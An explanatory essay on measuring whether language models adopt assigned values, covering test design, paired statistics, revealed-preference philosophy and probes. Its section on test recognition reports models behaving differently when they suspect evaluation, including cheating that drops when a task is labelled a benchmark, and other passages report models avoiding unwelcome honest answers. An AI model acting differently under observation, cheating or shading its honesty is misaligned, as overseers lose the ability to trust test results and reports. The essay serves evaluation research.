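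So a persona prompt can affect the processes by which a model chooses, at least in Gemma. It's unclear how far this extends, because the same steering had no comparable effect in Qwen and the persona prompts described in detail which tasks each character liked. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the default assistant's probe correlated with the character's preferences at only −0.10. Probes did carry over to characters trained into a smaller Llama model, so training doesn't always have this effect.

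Role-played characters also keep some of the default assistant's other features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-3-4B speaking as itself, playing one of four characters and writing a story. In a middle layer, 44 of the features they studied were present in both the assistant and the role-played characters, but only seven were present in both the assistant and the stories. Strengthening certain early features made the assistant reappear after a character had begun to speak. If larger models work similarly, the assistant's usual tendencies could interfere with a role even when the model doesn't refuse to play it. This could also explain the drop that Huang and colleagues found.

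### What right and wrong choices can show

A model can correctly answer "which action best reflects equality?" or write a good essay in favour of equality without having adopted the value, since models can argue either side of most questions on request. Evidence of adoption has to come from changes in the choices a model makes when nobody has mentioned the value.

Failure is ambiguous in a different way. Suppose two steered models each choose the fairer budget in 55% of cases. When asked directly, one can identify the fairer budget 60% of the time and the other 95%. The first model chooses the fairer budget nearly as often as it can recognise it, so its developer should start by explaining what equality requires. The second usually recognises the fairer budget but often proposes another, so more explanation would probably do little. Because their behavioural scores are the same, only a competence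 check on the same cases can distinguish the two models.

A model can also fail the check for irrelevant reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still show the relevant capacity by giving the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Passing the check can mislead too, because recognising the fairer of two finished budgets is easier than drafting one. A model that picks the right budget from a set of options and then writes an unequal one may have adopted equality but lack the skill to plan for it. Asking the model to draft the most equal budget it can, and comparing that with the budget it writes when equality isn't requested, would distinguish a lack of skill from a failure to adopt the value better than another multiple-choice question would.

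## How should a behavioural test of an assigned value be built?

Suppose a charitable foundation uses an assistant to rank grant applications, and the developer has given it the value "favour those in greatest need". The assistant agrees on a questionnaire that need should come first, and when asked which of two applicants serves needier people, it usually answers correctly. The developer still has to find out whether need affects the rankings when nobody mentions need.

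### Writing the tasks

The developer first has to define "greatest need", which could mean the people who are worst off or the largest total hardship. Forty people sleeping outdoors come before four thousand people in damp flats under the first definition, but might not under the second. In this example, the developer means the people who are worst off.

The test also needs a competing value, because otherwise an assistant could favour needy applicants just because their projects are good. "Help the most people" works well because it gives the assistant a legitimate reason to choose differently, and the developer can vary the number of people helped.

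Each task makes the two aims conflict without naming either, as the scenarios in AIRiskDilemmas, ConflictScope and Agent-ValueBench do for other values. In one task, a programme officer has $20,000 left and asks the assistant to rank two applications for the board. A night shelter would take in 40 people who now sleep outdoors, and a swimming club would buy a minibus to take 160 children to lessons. The applications give these facts but never use the word "need", because the assistant could match that word to its system prompt.

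Irrelevant differences can also decide a ranking. The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* preferred to answer well-written questions, so a shelter with a clumsy application might rank lower because of its writing. Many also favoured an option because of its position. When choosing between professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one by odds of 257 to 1. The developer should therefore randomise the order of the options and the quality of the writing across tasks, then give the steered and unsteered assistants identical tasks.

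Before the developer runs the test, two grant officers read each pair and decide whose clients are worse off. The developer drops the pairs on which they disagree. In the remaining pairs, a response counts as favouring need only if it ranks the worse-off group first. The developer also decides in advance how to score ties and requests for more information. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the developer might be tempted to count a warm paragraph about the shelter as a partial success.

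Finally, the developer varies how much the value costs to follow. There are 200 pairs, and the developer randomly assigns 50 to each of four cost levels by changing how many people the rival project would help. The results might look like this:

| People the rival project helps, per person the needier one helps | Baseline favours need | Steered assistant favours need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 92% |
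| 2 | 62% | 76% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% |
| 8 | 16% | 26% |
| All 200 tasks | 50% | 62% |

If the developer had tested only the lowest ratio, it would have measured an effect of 8 points, half the effect at a ratio of 4, because the baseline already favoured need in most of those tasks. Interpolating between the levels in the table gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between need and the number of people helped. The two applications win equally often when the rival helps about 2.8 times as many people in the baseline, and about 4.4 times as many after steering. A foundation can more easily judge whether it wanted that trade-off than whether it wanted a rise of 12 points.

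### What to compare it with

The baseline shows how often the assistant favoured need without the instruction, but it can't show that the content of the instruction caused the change. Two more versions of the assistant help test whether it did.

| Instruction added to the system prompt | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| none (baseline) | the assistant already ranked applications this way |
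| favour applications that would help the most people | any instruction about values shifts rankings towards need |
| an equally long instruction about date formats | any extra text shifts rankings towards need |

Steering towards the rival value should lower the share of rankings that favour need. If it raises the share too, perhaps both instructions just make the assistant focus more on the people a grant would serve. The rival value is a better opposite than "favour the well-off", which a model might resist for reasons unrelated to the test.

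The instruction about dates should have no effect. If it raised the share from 50% to 58%, only four of the 12 points could be attributed to the value. For activation steering, the equivalent control is steering along a random direction at the same strength. For fine-tuning, it is the same amount of training on unrelated examples.

The steered assistant also needs two checks, each run in a separate conversation so that neither can influence the rankings. The manipulation check is the questionnaire, where the assistant's answers about need should change. In the competence check, the assistant reads the same 200 pairs and identifies the worse-off group in each. If it is right 95% of the time, a failure to recognise need can't explain most of the 76 rankings that didn't favour the worse-off group.

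One version of the test should also explicitly order the model to put the worse-off group first, whatever the numbers. If even that doesn't change the rankings, the task is probably too insensitive to test anything subtler. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for maximum effort similarly showed that their essay test could detect an improvement.

### How certain is a 12-point difference?

The steered assistant favoured need in 124 of 200 decisions and the baseline in 100. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

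√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) = 0.049

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 22 points. Steering probably had some effect, but it could be anywhere from trivial to large.

The samples aren't independent, though, because both versions ranked the same 200 pairs. Almost any assistant would put the shelter first in some of them and second in others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one score from the other task by task, which removes the variation that the two versions share. A task counts as +1 if steering moved the needier applicant into first place, −1 if it moved that applicant out, and 0 if the ranking stayed the same. The standard error is then

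√((share of tasks that changed − difference²) / number of tasks)

Two very different patterns could produce the same 12 points:

| Changed towards need | Changed away from need | Unchanged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 156 | 6 to 18 points |
| 62 | 38 | 100 | 2 to 22 points |

In the first row, most rankings stayed the same, so pairing narrows the interval by about a third. In the second, the baseline's choice on a task doesn't predict the steered choice, so pairing doesn't narrow the interval. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every task.

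Repeating a task adds less information than writing a new one, because the task's details stay the same. Suppose the developer had written only 50 tasks and run each four times per version, again getting 124 and 100 decisions in favour of need. If the assistant gave the same answer every time, there would be only 50 independent observations per version, and the unpaired interval would run from about −7 to 31 points. Treating them as 200 would make an inconclusive result look significant. In a real reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the dependence between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

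The test should average the repeats for each task before comparing the versions. It should also treat tasks adapted from the same application as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups like these instead of single answers.

Repeats still reduce the randomness in each task's score, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, while no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is not a good substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between tasks.

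Detecting a smaller effect would take many more tasks. If 22% of rankings changed, as in the first row of the table, the developer would need about 680 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Adding versions of the assistant also raises the chance of a false alarm, since four versions allow six pairwise comparisons. *evalci* can correct for all six, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to three or more sets of scores. Naming the main comparison beforehand also helps. Here it should be between the need version and the date-formats version, because they differ only in what the instruction is about.

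### Making models do the tasks they choose

Whichever applicant the assistant ranks first, it loses nothing. In August 2026, *AI Revealed Preferences* tried to give models a stake in their choices by making them carry out whatever they picked. Twenty models from ten companies wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then began the chosen task. There were three experiments:

- Length: the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, with twice as many items in the longer one. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
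- Questions: the models chose which of two questions to answer, from 200 in ten categories. One category was "leisure", made up of questions designed to draw out the kind of text that models write when they can write anything.
- Occupations: the models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from a benchmark called GDPval.

Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions most, and all 20 tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgements.

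Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The effect was −310 Elo points, so models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Among occupational sectors, models ranked scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest, although they agreed less about sectors than about kinds of question (median rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.79).

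Some of these preferences may be for something else the questions in a category share. Language models supplied many of the labels, and every task was in English. The researchers stopped the occupational tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose. Nobody steered the models, so the results describe only their default preferences.

The researchers compare their design to economics experiments in which participants receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. That works because participants care what they receive, but whether a model cares which task it gets is close to what the experiment is meant to test. A person who agrees to sort 160 words gives up time, while a model produces more text, which may not be a loss to it. Requiring the model to do the task it picks could still change its choices, and running the same pairs with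 and without that requirement would show whether it does.

*Social Priors* (2026) reuses the design and improves it by presenting every pair of tasks in both orders and letting the model decline both. Without the option to decline, the test could not distinguish a model that would gladly do either task from one that would rather do neither, if both slightly preferred sorting to unit conversion.

As in the Campbell paradigm, the grant test can estimate an action's difficulty from how rarely the unsteered assistant chooses it, without settling whether a model can lose anything. An action may be harder to choose because it helps fewer people. It could also require tedious work, which models tend to avoid, if the evidence of hardship is in a 40-page appendix that the assistant has to open. The officer could also mention that the board loves the swimming club. If the assigned value still changes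 the rankings under these conditions, it can compete with other influences on the model's behaviour.

### Models that recognise the test

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks the grants are real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. For a random pair of transcripts, one of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. The models were asked directly, so these results don't show how often they consider whether they are being tested during a task.

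Reading the assistant's responses for signs of suspicion isn't enough to tell whether it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed the test.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

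A model's guess about what a test is for may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Stating that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than as a test of safety.

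In the grant test, the steered assistant's prompt includes an instruction about need, and the assistant then sees a shelter competing with a swimming club, so it can guess the test's purpose more easily than the baseline can. Any effect of recognising the test would be larger for the steered assistant and wouldn't cancel out in the comparison. *AI Revealed Preferences* has less of this problem, because most of its choices have no obvious right answer.

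The developer can hide the conflicting pairs among ordinary applications. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' suspicions depend more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Checking that an officer would really make such a request is therefore better than adding invented letterheads. The developer can also run a version that states the purpose of the test. If that raises the share favouring need from 62% to 80%, a weaker suspicion of that purpose in the original version could explain much of the original 12 points. If the share changes little, recognition of the test is a less likely explanation.

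Companies don't always measure how awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic flagged 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 because awareness of a test seemed to shape what the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the behaviour changed or by how much.

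Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users, even though researchers had deliberately trained it to treat tests differently. The paper calls this recognition the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, and measures it without removing it. The grant developer has the same problem until the assistant ranks real applications for real officers.

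### Scenarios and scores that come from models

Writing 200 pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a model write them. Bloom, Anthropic's tool for building behavioural tests, starts from a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios meant to elicit it, and reports measures of validity and diversity. A model given the test's purpose may write scenarios that reveal it, or repeat the same scenario many times with different names.

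The writer's style can also affect results. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real coding work by different models. All six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model did the work accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The grant developer could start from real applications with the names removed, have models from several companies adapt them, and check whether the effect of steering depends on which model adapted them. Grant officers should still read every pair, since several models may portray needy applicants in the same way.

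A short program can read which application came first, so a ranking doesn't need a model judge. If the developer also wants to score the written recommendations, they need a judge, and its biases matter. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher ratings, while the ratings from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each changed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

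Hiding the author's name deals with that bias, but the steered assistant's vocabulary may still reveal which version wrote the text. A judge could give the steered text credit for mentioning hardship even where it recommends the swimming club. The developer should have people score a sample from each version and compare the judge's errors between versions, because errors that affect both equally distort the comparison less than errors that favour the steered text.

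### Refusals and missing answers

Some assistants will refuse to rank a shelter against a swimming club. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) compared models' responses to opposing framings of public controversies and found a trade-off between refusing and expressing values. Dropping refusals would hide this trade-off and could bias the result, because models may refuse most often in the hardest cases.

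Suppose the baseline assistant ranks all 200 pairs and favours need in 100. The steered assistant ranks 180, favours need in 112 and declines the other 20. That is 62% of the pairs it ranked. Across all 200 pairs, the share would be 56% if it had ranked against need in all 20 it declined, and 66% if it had favoured need in all 20. The effect is therefore between 6 and 16 points, before allowing for sampling error.

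The developer can narrow that range by asking again for a ranking, with the same wording for every version, and reporting the first and second answers separately. But a second answer given under pressure may not match what the assistant would do in ordinary use. The refusals are also a result, because the foundation may want the assistant to hand hard choices back to the officer.

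## Which kind of evidence should count?

The foundation's assistant agrees that need should come first, but it ranks the less needy applicant first in 76 of 200 tasks. One observer might conclude that the developer failed to give it that value. Another might think it has the value but something else interferes, and a third might think neither description is quite right. More tasks wouldn't settle this, because the three disagree about what it means for a model to have a value.

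### The case for choices

The behavioural view is that the rankings decide. The argument is short:

1. People give a model a value in order to change what it does.
2. Agreeing with a statement costs a model nothing, so its answers can change while everything else stays the same.
3. Therefore, when answers and choices conflict, the choices show what the model values.

Economists have an older approach to using choices as evidence, called revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Economists widely considered utility unmeasurable, so Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of demand without it, using only observable choices. His main rule was that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could afford another won't buy the second when they can afford the first. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that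 a stronger rule has the same implications for demand as assuming that shoppers rank their options consistently. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, much as Zhou and Ackerman did with language models.

Beck distinguishes this research programme from two stronger claims, that economists should accept only choices as evidence of preferences and that a preference is only a pattern in choices. If the second claim is true, the assistant's rankings determine by definition what it prefers.

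### What a choice leaves open

The main objection is that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the chooser believed. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi this way will predict her later choices badly. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He agrees with its defenders that theories should be testable, but argues that testable theories can still refer to subjective states. The problem is obvious in games such as the ultimatum game, where players act on what they expect from each other.

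The same problem arises when a model decides whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the disease, *M* the cost of missing a case and *F* the cost of a needless test. Testing is worthwhile if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If the model orders the test when it puts the probability *p* that the patient has the condition at 0.4, it must count a missed case as more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless test, and if it puts *p* at 0.1, more than nine times as bad. The same choice can therefore reveal mild or extreme caution, depending on the model's estimate of *p*.

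One solution is to measure the model's beliefs too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then calculate which costs best explain those decisions. This is sensible, but it relies on what the model states, so it gives up the idea that choices alone are enough.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some evidence that such statements are good enough for this purpose. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney screening, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They assumed that a model had a single hidden degree of belief about each case, estimated it from some of the outputs, and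 used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Stated probabilities measured the hidden belief relatively well, especially in the most capable models. These beliefs all concern facts, though, and a model may report its probabilities more reliably than its priorities.

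Whether choices look consistent also depends on how we describe the options. In another of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. Her preferences look inconsistent until we describe the second option as "tea before an important meeting". Redescribing the options can make any model look consistent, for instance by treating privacy in a nurse's question and privacy in a manager's question as different things. But a finer description covers fewer cases, so it is less useful for predicting new ones.

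Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to raise a different difficulty. Two prisoners who follow a moral rule against betraying each other will act as if they cared about each other's sentences, even if they don't. Training a language model to refuse certain requests or defer to users could have the same effect. If an assistant ranks the swimming club first because the programme officer seems to like it, the ranking doesn't show that the assistant considers need unimportant.

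Another objection is that if a preference is only a pattern in choices, it can't explain those choices, because nothing causes itself. A developer who says that the assistant favours shelters because it now values need would be saying that it favours shelters because it favours shelters. One reply is that we often explain things by their dispositions, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. That explanation is informative because it implies that the glass would also have broken under other blows. Similarly, saying that the assistant values need implies something about how it would treat applications it hasn't seen yet.

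These objections are strongest against inferences from a single choice. They are much weaker if the developer has varied the tasks, checked that the assistant understands them, and asked what it expects each project to achieve. If steering still doesn't change the rankings, the assistant's beliefs and poorly described options are unlikely to explain why, and the new value seems to be of little use to the foundation.

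### The case for stated opinions

The best argument for questionnaires is that a ranking reflects more than the assistant's values. It also depends on the assistant's skill at reading applications, its beliefs about the projects and its training to defer or refuse. A direct question avoids most of these other influences. An assistant that misreads a table of incomes will rank applicants badly, but the mistake won't affect its answer when asked whether need should come first.

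Questionnaires are also easy to run, and every model can answer the same forty items, whereas a grant-ranking test is of little use to someone who deploys a medical assistant. An answer is itself behaviour when a user wants to know what the model thinks. If a board member asks whether the foundation should put need first, the assistant's opinion may influence more money than any single ranking.

Words can also express distinctions that don't show up in choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. An assistant's ranking would be the same whether it favoured the shelter out of concern for its residents or to protect the foundation's reputation.

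If the assistant picks the shelter half the time and the club half the time, it may consider them equally good, or it may be unable to compare them. We can test this by raising the shelter's offer from 40 beds to 60. If the assistant had considered the two equally good, it should now usually pick the shelter. If the split stays even, it may be unable to compare the projects, or it may be ignoring the number of beds. Asking the assistant directly is quicker, and an answer such as "it depends" would be informative.

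This case is weakest in its claim that direct questions isolate a value, because training affects answers as well as choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, stayed neutral on most of the general questions that Gu and colleagues asked but took sides in their scenarios. A model may also give a board member a different answer than it gives on a questionnaire, so the point that opinions are behaviour supports testing realistic conversations more than it supports the PVQ-40. Stated opinions are good evidence about a model's views in conversations similar to the test, and they are a useful check on why a choice went wrong, but they can't show that the value affects choices.

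### A value as a pattern

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) rejects the assumption that either words or actions must settle what a person believes. He describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, their good essays surprise her, and her bias affects her grading.

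Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, including what one would say, do, feel and infer. A person can have only part of the cluster, and there is no sharp line for how much is enough to count as believing. Juliet is therefore an in-between case. It isn't quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality or that she doesn't, and there is no hidden fact about what she "really" believes. An accurate answer describes how she responds in different situations. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a student advising a Black friend about Juliet's class can say that she doesn't.

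Schwitzgebel's argument concerns beliefs, but it extends naturally to values, which also show in many kinds of response. Philosophers have proposed four other readings of cases like Juliet's, and each has a counterpart for the grant assistant:

- It values need, and something like habit produces the contrary rankings. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler take this view of people, because they tie belief to thoughtful responses that change with evidence.
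- It doesn't value need, whatever it says. David Hunter gives priority to conduct in this way.
- It values need in some contexts and not in others. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, argues that people's confidence can be highly sensitive to context.
- It both values need and doesn't. Brie Gertler seems to accept contradictory beliefs of this kind.

The first reading requires evidence that a model's answers respond to reasons better than its choices do. Schwitzgebel doubts that this division is clean even in people, since their habits often adjust to evidence and their stated views often don't.

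The third is more plausible for a model than for a person, since a new prompt can change a model so much. But a change of context between conversations can't explain how an assistant can write a warm paragraph about homelessness and rank the swimming club first in the same response. Juliet can likewise undervalue a Black student's essay while agreeing with its defence of racial equality.

Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, objects to the compromise, arguing that when speech and action conflict, only one of them can be part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel replies to this kind of view that both matter to us, but if forced to choose, he would say that Juliet holds the racist belief, because that answer better fits her daily behaviour. A defender of the dispositional view can therefore agree with the behavioural view that this is the less misleading simple answer,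 while denying that it is the whole truth.

The view would be too weak if any failure could count as an exception. A person who believes the ice is thin might not warn a skater he hasn't seen, and that doesn't count against the belief. Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the description useless. The grant assistant has a good excuse if the evidence of need was in a file it couldn't open, but not if it disregards need whenever an officer mentions another preference, because officers do that constantly.

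### Applying the view to language models

Schwitzgebel applies the idea to AI in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks full belief involves conscious experience, so he introduces "belief*" for the behavioural part alone. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely contradicts it, and keeps to it unless new evidence appears. By this standard, the grant assistant meets the condition about what it says but only partly meets the one about what it relies on.

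Schwitzgebel judged in early 2025 that models generally fell short, noting that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Those models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the most capable models are more coherent, at least about matters of fact.

Other philosophers focus on whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to predict what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character had many conversations during the day, and the party gradually took shape. It is hard to explain what those conversations had in common without attributing the goal to the character. This is a good argument for attributing that goal, but a weaker one for attributing a value, because a value should also show in situations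 that the character's description didn't anticipate.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can report what drives their choices. Eight model configurations chose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, including safety and efficacy. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used each configuration's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute a model named was the most important one according to the weights only 61% of the time.

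That 61% should be compared with the rate expected from guessing and the highest rate possible, rather than with 25% and 100%. A model will normally name an attribute on which its chosen option is better, and often there are only one or two. If ratings are random and a model always picks the option that is better on more attributes, naming one of those attributes at random would match about 59% of the time when the predicted choice is right. When the prediction is wrong, the two attributes favour different options and can't match, which lowers the guessing rate to roughly 48% and limits the highest possible rate to about 80%. The models' explanations therefore did somewhat better than guessing but fell well short of that limit. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that the choices follow stable priorities that the models can only partly describe.

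Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes the AI researcher Daniel Paleka, who draws a related distinction between strong and weak preferences. A strong preference persists across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing. A weak one shows up in an average over many trials but flips under different conditions. For example, an assistant that favours need in 62% of tasks might do so at about that rate everywhere. Or, if half the applications are formal letters and half are web forms, it might favour need in 95% of tasks with letters and 29% with web forms. Only the breakdown by format distinguishes the two cases, and a developer who switched entirely to web forms could see a rate of about 62% in the first case and 29% in the second.

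Nottingham concludes that utility functions are a poor way to think about language models, partly because the models' output is random. Randomness alone is a weak reason, since economists routinely fit utility functions to people who choose inconsistently. Preferences that flip with context are a better reason, because a utility function fitted in one setting may predict little in another.

### What internal evidence adds

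If a value is a pattern of responses, evidence from a model's activations can't outweigh that pattern, but it can help explain the pattern and predict untested cases. Those who think of values as internal states would give such evidence more weight. On either view, finding information about a value inside a model isn't enough to show that the model holds it. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. Freedman and Toni summarise these as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy has no obvious equivalent for values, but use clearly does, because a value must help produce a model's choices in order to guide them.

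A probe can predict a model's preferences accurately even when steering along the probe's direction doesn't control the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on models' task preferences. The probes predicted preferences for new tasks better in Qwen than in Gemma (correlations of 0.94 and 0.87), but steering controlled choices only in Gemma. Within Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. Later layers may partly record a preference that has already affected the choice. Pradhan and colleagues similarly found that Ministral's activations revealed its own political position even when its advice followed the user's.

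A probe may also detect something other than a preference. Gemma's probe could have learned which topics the model likes without detecting any evaluation. To check, Gilg and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on the output of a separate model that represents only the content of a text. By default, both probes scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When Gemma played an evil character, only Gemma's probe reversed this order, which is evidence that it tracks more than the topic. But Gemma's probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, so "preference" may be too narrow a name for what it detects.

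Interventions are better evidence than probes that a model uses a direction, but they also have limits. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the Gemma experiments, found only a weak effect of steering, whereas the later experiments moved the default assistant's choices from about 1% to 99%. A weak effect may mean that researchers intervened in the wrong place. A strong effect shows that steering along a direction can change choices, but the model's ordinary choices may not depend on that direction. A researcher could test whether they do by removing the direction and checking whether the model's usual preferences disappear.

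### Matching the evidence to the purpose

People who use steered models need to predict particular responses, and which responses matter depends on the job. They rarely need to know whether a model "really" has a value. Suppose the grant developer has three results, and four people want to use the same steered model.

| Purpose | Questionnaire answers match those of staff who put need first | Rankings favour need in 62% of tasks, up from 50% | No improper payment in 300 agent runs |
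|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate a staff survey | probably enough | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| Advise an officer who wants more weight on need | too little | enough, if the officer wanted a modest change | not relevant |
| Make small, reversible payments | too little | too little | probably enough |
| Claim that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is improper | too little | too little | too little |

The survey researcher needs the right answers in the right proportions, including the disagreements among staff. It doesn't matter if the model is only following an instruction, as long as the instruction works for every survey question.

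For the personalised assistant, both opinions and choices matter, because the officer may ask for either its view or a ranking. A shift from 50% to 62% could be exactly what the officer wanted. The shift needs to hold however this officer words requests, but a preference that flips in unfamiliar contexts may be tolerable if the officer can read each recommendation and reject it.

An agent that sends payments gets less supervision, so the developer needs records of what it did in the harness the foundation will use. An agent that makes improper payments in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no improper payments in 300 runs therefore makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. That may be good enough for $50 payments that the foundation can reverse.

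That isn't enough to support the claim about one payment in 1,000 with the same confidence, which would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the figure would apply only to tasks like those in the test. Nottingham also quotes two definitions from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. A system is "practically aligned" if it doesn't misbehave on any input it will in fact receive, and "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would make it misbehave. No number of ordinary runs could establish full alignment, and establishing practical alignment requires knowing what the agent will face, including people who try to trick it.

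Internal evidence is most valuable for safety claims, because tests of behaviour can't cover every input. But the reversal in Gemma's probe shows the risk of relying on a probe to detect unsafe behaviour. By default, the probe gave higher scores to harmless tasks, which the model favoured, but harmful tasks scored higher when the model played the evil character. An auditor who had checked the probe only on the default assistant and took a high score as a sign of safety would then have approved harmful tasks.
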